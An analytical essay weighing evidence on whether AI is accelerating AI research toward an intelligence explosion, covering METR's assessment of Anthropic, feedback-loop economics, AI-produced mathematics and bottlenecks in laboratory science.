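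OpenAI announced in its September 2026 report, *Research acceleration*, that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. The same report also contains weaker results, which Naam examines. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human intervention 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of the year, the task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time was only about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average.

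Both claims can be true, because an intern can finish a three-day job if somebody steps in when it goes wrong. Help Net Security reported in September that people had intervened in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. But the 15-minute figure means that, at least up to July, OpenAI did not have a system it could leave alone to do research.

Companies also ask their staff how much faster AI makes them. The answers vary enormously:

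- Technical workers in a METR survey published in May 2026 reported a gain of 1.4 to 2 times.
- Anthropic's staff reported about 4 times in the document that accompanied Mythos Preview in April.
- In informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, Anthropic employees put the gain from the latest model at up to 12 times in October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

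METR treated the Slack polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because a speedup for individual employees may not mean an equal speedup for the company. It had made a similar criticism in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, citing its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Developers in its 2025 trial had been wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

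How a company uses its chips may be better evidence of how useful coding agents are than what its staff believe. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Chips running coding agents can't be used for experiments, so OpenAI presumably thinks the agents are worth it. But the company didn't give the share itself, so the rise could have started from almost nothing.

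### Why a larger share need not mean faster progress

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies here. If Claude's 26% of the research took no time and nothing else changed, the research as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. If Claude's share were 80%, it would go at most five times as fast, and even that assumes nobody had to wait for a training run.

Shares of code are even harder to convert into speed. If an engineer wrote 100 lines a day in 2024 and now merges 800, of which Claude writes 640, the engineer's own output has risen to 160 lines. On these round numbers, Claude's code has added to what people wrote before rather than replacing it. The extra code will include some that matters a great deal and some tools and tests that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, all counted equally.

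The work that people still do may also limit the pace of AI development. Hindustan Times notes that building a model takes theorists, programmers, systems engineers, data specialists and safety teams, and that AI helps some of them much more than others. For instance, AI systems may not be able to negotiate for a collection of undigitised scientific papers for some time. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects this kind of friction to prevent a runaway process even as models become central to their own development. He argues that as a company puts more agents and compute into a problem, a larger share of their effort is repeated or lost.

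AI can contribute substantially to research even though Claude does no tasks fully autonomously. A researcher who gets a bug fixed in a minute instead of an afternoon works faster, but the index would still count the project as hers. According to Infobae, Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant. METR had criticised the February risk report for missing the possibility that research could accelerate substantially well before anyone fully automated it. The share of automated work therefore sets neither a minimum nor a maximum on the speed-up, so one has to measure the pace of progress separately.

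### How fast the models are improving

Two public measures track overall progress. METR's time horizon is based on the length of tasks, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores on many tests into one number. According to Naam, Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a five-point gain on the ECI corresponds to roughly a doubling of the time horizon.

Time horizons have been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. But METR regards results above 16 hours as unreliable because it currently has too few tasks that long. Mythos Preview had already reached that level by spring 2026, so the measure can't show whether progress has sped up since then.

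The ECI has no such ceiling yet, and Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes the index's public curve as looking like steady, rapid growth. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz allows that released models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise an unchanged rate. But companies hold back some of their best models, which the public curve therefore left out.

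Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work METR staff did at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. The estimate relies mostly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In other words, one year brought about two years' worth of the earlier progress. (Forethought's forecast, for comparison, asked how likely AI was to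 bring three years' progress in one.)

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of it. If so, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times the old rate. That is far below the 12-fold gain in the Slack polls, as one would expect if individual speed-ups are mostly lost to other delays.

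The estimate could be too high for several reasons. The index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, where AI has improved most. Infobae reports METR's concern that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later growth look fast. According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4 times. METR said this gap may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, in which case part of the acceleration is an artefact, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

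Outsiders cannot settle this, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, that AI was speeding up research by an amount that is hard to state exactly, and that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks.

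Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. The estimate is somewhat more credible because METR did not expect this result. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the report that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

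An intelligence explosion requires the speed-up itself to keep growing as the models improve, so a doubled pace is not enough, since it could be a single step up. The published estimates rise from at least 1.5 in the document for Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 and 1.9 in METR's report, all within about six weeks. But METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 because it includes added data from unreleased models, so the rise reflects better data at least as much as faster progress. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data over the next twelve months, but said that it wasn't confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of the obstacles had changed several times during the work.

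### How strong the loop would have to be

According to two outside calculations from 2026, AI's contribution to AI research is not yet large enough to sustain itself, though their estimates of the shortfall differ.

Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. In Yudkowsky's terms, this puts k between 0.1 and 0.2, and it would have to reach 1. An improvement worth 100 points would then lead to another 10 to 20, those to another 1 to 4, and so on, for a total of 111 to 125. Feedback of that size is useful to a company but far too weak to cause an intelligence explosion.

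OpenAI's task data are central to his case. He compares the 15-minute horizon OpenAI measured on its own research with the horizons benchmarks would suggest. Extrapolations from ECI scores suggest that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol should succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 4 hours, and GPT-6 Astra on tasks of about 11 hours. These horizons are 16 and 44 times longer than the one OpenAI measured. *AI 2027*, a scenario of a fast takeoff, had also predicted about 11 hours by July 2026. Reliability matters because research strings many tasks together. If a system succeeds on 86% of short tasks and its failures are independent, it completes ten in a row only 22% of the time.

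Naam grants that the comparison is not like for like. Real research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, and OpenAI counts any human intervention as a failure, although an agent that needs one correction in four hours still saves a researcher most of that time. Agents can also notice some of their own mistakes and try again, which the 22% calculation leaves out. His other arguments, as Noahpinion summarises them, are that research has diminishing returns, that faster progress would need exponentially more compute and money, and that nobody had seen progress accelerate. He made the last point in September, and METR's report has since weakened it, at least for Anthropic.

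*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists, sets out its calculation more fully. It multiplies three quantities:

1. The return to research, meaning how much software efficiency rises when research effort rises by 1%. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so this is about 1.
2. The effect of efficiency on capability. In Epoch AI's data, doubling the effective compute used in training adds about 4.5 points to the ECI.
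3. The effect of capability on research, meaning how much one more ECI point adds to a company's research effort.

The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1. Given the first two values, this happens when one extra point raises research effort by at least 15%. At that threshold, one extra point raises research effort by 15%, which in time makes software 15% more efficient, which adds about one more point. If the effect is smaller, each round adds less than the one before.

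Nobody has measured the third quantity. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough guess at it from 16 ECI points of progress, the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. They assume that AI gave researchers no help at the start and made them four times as productive by the end, as Anthropic's staff reported. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is 9% a point. Each point therefore returns a little over half a point, and the loop would have to be about 1.7 times stronger to return a full point.

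They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also note that labour is only part of research, so a company gains less than its staff do. The table shows the same calculation for the other survey answers. The last column uses the salary-based estimate that labour makes up a third of research effort.

| Speed-up reported by staff | Gain per ECI point | Loop must be stronger by | If labour is a third of research |
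|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times (METR survey, low end) | 2% | 7 times | 21 times |
| 2 times (METR survey, high end) | 4% | 3.5 times | 10 times |
| 4 times (Mythos Preview) | 9% | 1.7 times | 5 times |
| 12 times (Slack polls, October) | 16% | already at the threshold | 3 times |

The last row is too generous, because models had gained more than 16 points by October. Still, the table shows that Naam's 5 to 10 times and the economists' 1.7 are closer than they look. Either a lower estimate of the speed-up or a smaller role for labour is enough to get from the economists' figure to Naam's.

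Other inputs could move the answer the other way. The estimate that efficiency triples each year comes from a 2024 study of the first phase of training, and a later estimate for the whole process of building a model is tenfold a year. At that rate, if research effort still tripled each year, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7%, below the guess of 9%. But research effort has probably grown faster than threefold lately, given how much more compute OpenAI spends on coding agents, which would raise the threshold again. Nobody has current figures for the growth of both efficiency and research effort.

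The 9% is also an average over about a year and a half, while the hypothesis depends on the effect of the next point. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is increasing. They say the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because nobody could do research with either of the early models.

The missing quantity can also be estimated without surveys. Older work on the trade-off between better models and more computation implies that one ECI point is worth 15–30% more AI labour. The effect on total research effort is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending used to run AI systems. For one ECI point to raise total research effort by 15%, a company would have to spend between half and all of its research budget on running AI systems. No company has published its share, but the authors think it was still low compared with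 spending on people and experiments. This suggests the loop is further from the threshold than the survey method implies, although the estimate dates from 2023 and combines two separate studies.

Passing the formula's threshold would not guarantee an explosion, because the loop could weaken afterwards as AI improves some parts of training more than others. If two necessary processes each use half the compute and AI cuts one's use to almost nothing, training becomes about twice as efficient and then stops improving until the other process improves too. The economists call this a growth spurt. They also distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising code against a clear score, from broad ones that matter to the wider economy. Narrow capabilities alone could keep the loop going, so benchmark scores might accelerate while a model's judgement, or its ability to learn in a new setting, improved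 much more slowly. METR's result is consistent with this, since it concerns only well-specified tasks.

In a research note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the paper, called its calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They found none of the evidence for bottlenecks overwhelming and wrote that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

Noahpinion describes an economic model by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find and that each unit of progress has taken more resources than the last. Against them, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research is like the problems on which AI has recently done best, because computers can check the results and much of the progress comes from persistence and from combining ideas from neighbouring fields. He estimates that an automated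 researcher working around the clock at ten times human speed would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person. His estimate covers only labour and leaves out the wait for experiments, on which most of the sceptics' case rests.

### What researchers expect

AI researchers disagree, partly along institutional lines. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 of them, held in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profit organisations. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered whether and how AI would automate AI research, what companies would do with such systems, and the risks and remedies.

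Most participants described the same path, in which AI first helps programmers, then takes over parts of research under human direction, and finally runs whole research projects. They disagreed about what happens next. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear route through gradual improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove.

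Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively, but participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth in sixteen of the interviews. Participants cited compute as a limit in eleven interviews and data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought an AI system could easily produce many ideas but would have difficulty telling the good ones from the bad.

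The participants explained the split in different ways. One researcher said that people inside the companies had watched one earlier objection after another turn out to be wrong. Academics described a culture that rewards scepticism, in which anyone who raises the subject risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some participants pointed out that believers tend to leave universities for the companies, and sceptics added that companies with investors have reasons to exaggerate. These explanations of why people hold their views don't show which side is right.

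The study cannot show how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, recruiting partly through papers on self-improvement and partly through personal contacts, and about one in seven took part. People who find the subject silly were probably less likely to accept. One author, working alone, sorted the answers into themes, and the team used Claude to classify participants' positions on the main questions. The definition participants heard described an intelligence explosion both as a process that gets faster each time and as exponential growth, which are different things. The interviews predate almost all of the evidence from 2026.

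The same holds for forecasts that METR collected in August 2025 on whether the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Experts gave this a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, gave it 8%. METR's later finding of a doubled pace at one company suggests that both groups would give higher chances now, but it doesn't refute their forecasts, because effective compute is not the same as test scores. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028 at 60%. Even if this happens, the successor might be only slightly better, or might take just as long to train.

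The most prominent statement of concern is the September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Clark and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They judge that preliminary evidence points to a loop that could radically accelerate progress despite diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. Because they say only that this could happen, their judgment is compatible with the economists' finding that the loop does not exist yet. Clark and Pachocki's support carries some weight because they can see data that outsiders can't. They also work for companies that benefit when people believe their systems are about to become extremely powerful, although a call for outside supervision seems an unlikely way to promote those systems.

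Chan and colleagues want governments to develop ways to slow an intelligence explosion, including a speed limit on the growth of capabilities and the ability to shut down high-stakes experiments. They first ask for information, proposing that auditors work inside the leading companies and that the companies report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving and how they divide their research spending. The spending reports would show what share goes to running AI researchers, a figure Cunningham and colleagues did not have.

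## Programming, mathematics and laboratory science compared

METR's finding that the pace doubled at Anthropic applies only to well-specified tasks, which make up much more of the work in some fields than in others. Mathematics is a useful test case because it needs no laboratory and AI systems improved at it very quickly in 2026. If fast progress in a non-physical domain were enough for an intelligence explosion, one should be happening in mathematics.

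The table compares the fields on three criteria. The first is the time and resources needed to check a result, because quick checks that use few resources let AI systems learn from their attempts and let people discard the failures. The second is whether progress in the field makes AI better, since a feedback loop exists only if it does. The third is whether progress requires material experiments, which limit how short each cycle of the loop can be.

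| Field | Can people check results cheaply and quickly? | Does progress make better AI? | Does it need material experiments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Often: tests can run in seconds, though they may miss bad design | Yes, if the program trains or runs AI systems | No |
| Mathematics | Yes, if someone has put the problem and proof into a form a computer can check; otherwise review can take months or years | Sometimes, through better algorithms or new training material | No |
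| Philosophy or strategy | No: philosophy has no agreed test, and a strategy may take years to succeed or fail | Perhaps, through better choices about what to research | Philosophy does not; strategy has to wait for events |
| Laboratory biology | Rarely: cells take time to grow and results are noisy | Seldom | Yes |

Only programming has favourable answers to all three questions, and only where the programs are part of AI development. Philosophy is free of physical delays but is still a poor candidate for an explosion. AI philosophers could write a million books in a day, but nobody could reliably tell whether the later books were better than the earlier ones.

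### From test questions to open problems

FrontierMath, a test from the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. When its hardest part, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

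The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors that had affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the new Tier 4 has 43 problems instead of 50. The corrections explain little of the rise, because even if errors had made 42% of the original Tier 4 problems impossible, a perfect solver could still have scored 58%.

Unsolved problems are a harder test. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. The mathematician who runs the website listing these problems replied that "open" there means only that he doesn't know of a solution, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed.

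*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng et al., 2026) describes a test of a Google DeepMind system on 700 Erdős problems listed as open. The system addressed 13, of which eight already had solutions in the literature. Its solutions to the other five seemed to be new, a success rate of 0.7%. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a much better-known conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI reports that outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it.

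The largest release came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of these problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, so the published results cover about 9% of them and the claimed full solutions about 6%. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (International Business Times) reports that OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, so the true success rate may be higher.

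A low success rate matters less when each attempt takes little compute. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result used as much compute as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt used as much, the total would be about 32 hours of compute per problem with a published result. That is still very little for a research problem, provided someone can identify the correct proofs.

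### What people have verified

About 42% of the main results have a proof written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one argument. The error also invalidated a construction in two papers that depended on that argument. OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found these problems in an internal audit.

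At the end of November, the share of results with Lean proofs was still about 42%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious. He was mainly worried about the results without Lean proofs. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve, which would give outsiders a better idea of what it can do.

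Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to check that this statement means the same as the original problem. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet done this for the collection. The check should be easy in some cases. One paper claims that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a region that mathematicians had been unable to rule out. Its formal statement is only nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function.

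OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, had a different problem. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the argument in the accompanying paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does contain a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. So the result may be right even though the paper doesn't describe the proof that the computer checked.

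Outsiders can't yet judge OpenAI's claim that its model proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. The company has given the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced it is correct before releasing it.

Reading the proofs takes far longer than producing them. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, OpenAI said its model spent about 88 hours on Navier–Stokes, and formalisation and verification took another 17. Mathematicians were still trying to follow the argument nearly two months later. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

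The evidence shows that AI systems can now solve many research problems in mathematics, but it does not yet establish how many of the 372 results are correct or how many are important.

### Why a flood of theorems is not an explosion

An intelligence explosion in mathematics would require the results to improve the system that finds them. In OpenAI's release, the same model worked on all roughly 4,000 problems, and solving the first hundred did not make it better at solving the rest. Running it on another 4,000 would presumably produce another large batch of results. Such a model raises the pace of discovery once, and the pace then stays roughly level until developers train a better model or use more compute.

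Theorems help to prove other theorems. According to Leech and colleagues, the release includes a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions, and this proof relies on two other new results from the same release. Four other papers cite the result on the zeta function. Mathematics has always had this kind of feedback, which can make further theorems easier to reach without changing the person or AI system looking for them. Mistakes can also spread this way, as the sign error did.

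Mathematics could improve AI systems by producing better algorithms. The zeta result is unlikely to lead to any. It lets some algorithms work without the random choices they usually rely on, but Leech and colleagues note that the random versions are already fast.

A result announced on 26 October looks more promising. OpenAI and Anthropic each claimed that a model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT. This is the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no variables can be set so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves three of the variables. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis is that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) presents a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n, and reports that the model's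 result has been formalised in Lean.

Such a method can disprove the hypothesis and still be useless in practice. If it took 2^(n/log log n) steps, for example, the exponent for a million variables would fall from 1,000,000 to about 381,000, and no computer could finish either calculation. Ryan Williams, one of the computer scientists organising an independent review, told AFP that the result is theoretical but could make much more efficient computing possible. Russell Impagliazzo, who helped propose the hypothesis, said in the same interview (The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret*) that he expected no immediate consequences for almost anyone. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying matrices, so a faster method for 3-SAT would not directly speed it up.

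Developers could also train each new model on the previous model's checked proofs, much as AlphaZero learned from its own games, and mathematical ability might then grow with each model. OpenAI's release covers the work of a single model, so it is not evidence of such a loop. Even if the loop worked, its wider effects would depend on whether models that are better at mathematics are also better at AI research.

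### Laboratory biology

A better idea does less to speed up an experiment on living cells than it does to speed up programming or mathematics. In a report on AI in science, OpenAI (2026) lists both cognitive and logistical limits among the things that slow research. AI can help with reading, calculation and choosing the most promising experiments, but somebody still has to carry them out. OpenAI has also acknowledged that turning the right idea into a product or treatment can take years.

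In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured how much AI helped beginners in the laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI systems or with only the internet on a series of tasks that together modelled a virology procedure. The main outcome was completing the core of the procedure, which about 5% of the AI group and about 7% of the internet group did. The difference was not statistically significant. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but these differences were not significant either.

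So few people finished in either group that the trial could have detected only a very large effect on the main outcome. A moderate benefit is therefore still possible. The models used are also now more than a year old. The trial does show that a system can answer questions about biology without making a beginner good at laboratory work, because much of the skill lies in handling materials and noticing when something has gone wrong. It does not measure how AI affects experts, robotic laboratories or the rate of discovery.

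A dispute arose in September 2026 over Anthropic's statement that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. In *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), The New York Times reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, Claude built on years of human work, and the time it spent on the problem is a poor measure of how long such a discovery takes from the beginning.

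To measure how much AI speeds up biology, researchers would have to compare similar projects with and without AI, timing each from the first idea to a confirmed result. Deciding who deserves the credit would not provide that measurement. The trial and the dispute are reasons not to assume that progress in mathematics will carry over to laboratories at the same pace, but neither can show how fast laboratory science could become.

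### Judgement, taste and long projects

AI research also includes work that is hard to check, such as choosing a question or deciding when to abandon an approach. Skill at checkable tasks helps with this work only if it carries over, and the possibility that it won't is a version of Chalmers' correlation obstacle. Training on mathematics might teach a model to look for its own mistakes and to try a second method when the first fails, which are useful habits almost anywhere. Or it might teach the model only how to find answers that pass an automated check.

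The clearest experiment on this question supports both possibilities. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models adapted for reasoning and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had failed to transfer the gains to other areas. They then trained versions of one model on mathematics alone. Versions that learned by imitating worked solutions often lost some general ability, whereas versions that learned by reinforcement, with rewards for correct answers, generalised well to other subjects. The reinforcement result is encouraging for leading developers, who rely heavily on that method. But the other subjects were also scored, so the experiment is weaker evidence about tasks that nobody can grade.

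The Erdős result of May 2026 is better evidence of breadth. OpenAI says it came from a general-purpose model, with no special training for mathematics and no program to guide the search for a proof. A single system can therefore do original research in mathematics as well as ordinary work elsewhere. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the company thinks such abilities matter beyond mathematics. That is plausible, but experts could check the proof, so the result doesn't test judgement in fields without proofs.

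Models' taste in choosing problems is harder to assess. Anthropic's test of research detours suggests that models' judgement about what to do next is improving along with their checkable skills. In mathematics, several experts who read OpenAI's manuscripts doubted that anyone at the company would have thought of some of the questions, and suspected that the model had posed them. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked about this.

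If the model did choose some of the questions, the quality of its choices was uneven. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area and considered only seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). One specialist's opinion of 30 papers is limited evidence, and human mathematicians also write many papers that their colleagues ignore. But a computer can't identify the relevant papers by checking their proofs. In a February review of AI research, Anthropic (2026) argued that evaluation would have to move from solving problems to generating questions about which problems to solve.

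The evidence from whole research projects gives less support for transfer. Experts rejected both results from the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested. At least until July 2026, OpenAI's models could reliably finish only short research tasks alone. The 88-hour Navier–Stokes run shows that AI systems can work for a long time on one exactly stated problem, where a proof checker can catch mistakes before they spread. A research strategy has no equivalent safeguard, so a poor decision in the first week may go unnoticed for months.

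AI systems' judgement is therefore improving, but there is much less evidence that it is improving as fast as their skill in mathematics or programming. For an intelligence explosion, they would need good enough judgement to choose useful AI experiments, but not good judgement in every field. AI research eventually tests those choices, because developers can measure whether the next system is better.

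### The slowest necessary task

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks has a precedent in economics. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2017) argued that essential tasks that are hard to improve may limit growth even if AI performs everything else very well.

The slow task also comes to account for most of the spending. If a product requires two tasks that cost $50 each, and AI makes one a hundred times cheaper, the other accounts for 99% of the spending. Making the automated task another hundred times cheaper would save less than 50 cents.

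The effect on time depends on which steps have to follow one another. The durations in the table are invented but plausible, except in the last row, which uses OpenAI's times for Navier–Stokes. AI reduces the time needed to find an idea to 88 hours in the last two rows and to almost nothing in the others.

| Project | Time before AI | Time with AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug: 2 years of design, then 8 years of manufacturing and trials | 10 years | 8 years | 1.25 times |
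| Theorem: 1 year to find, then 1 year of human review | 2 years | about 1 year | 2 times |
| Theorem: 1 year to find, then 1 year of review, which a computer check replaces | 2 years | 105 hours | 167 times |

The two theorem rows differ in what the theorem is for. If people need to understand the proof, human review is necessary and limits how fast the work can go. If another program only needs to know that the theorem is true, a computer check may be enough. A slow task like human review limits a field only if nobody can replace it or do without its result.

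The argument also applies more to the length of each project than to the number of projects. A company with enough money and patients could test ten drugs at once and get ten results after eight years. If better design raised the success rate from one in ten to one in two, the same trials would produce five times as many useful drugs. These gains could matter a great deal to patients, but they would not produce a chain of improvements in which each depends on the last. At eight years per generation, the 49 successive generations in Chalmers' example would take 392 years.

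An intelligence explosion in software is limited only by the slow tasks within AI research. Clinical trials are not among them, so AI systems could improve rapidly while medicine changed much less. The slow tasks include training runs, judgements about what to try next and experiments that need scarce compute. Mathematics helps with these only where the difficulty is a well-defined problem, such as finding a faster algorithm. If the slow step is choosing between promising experiments, a system that is much better at proving theorems may do little to speed up the design of its successor.
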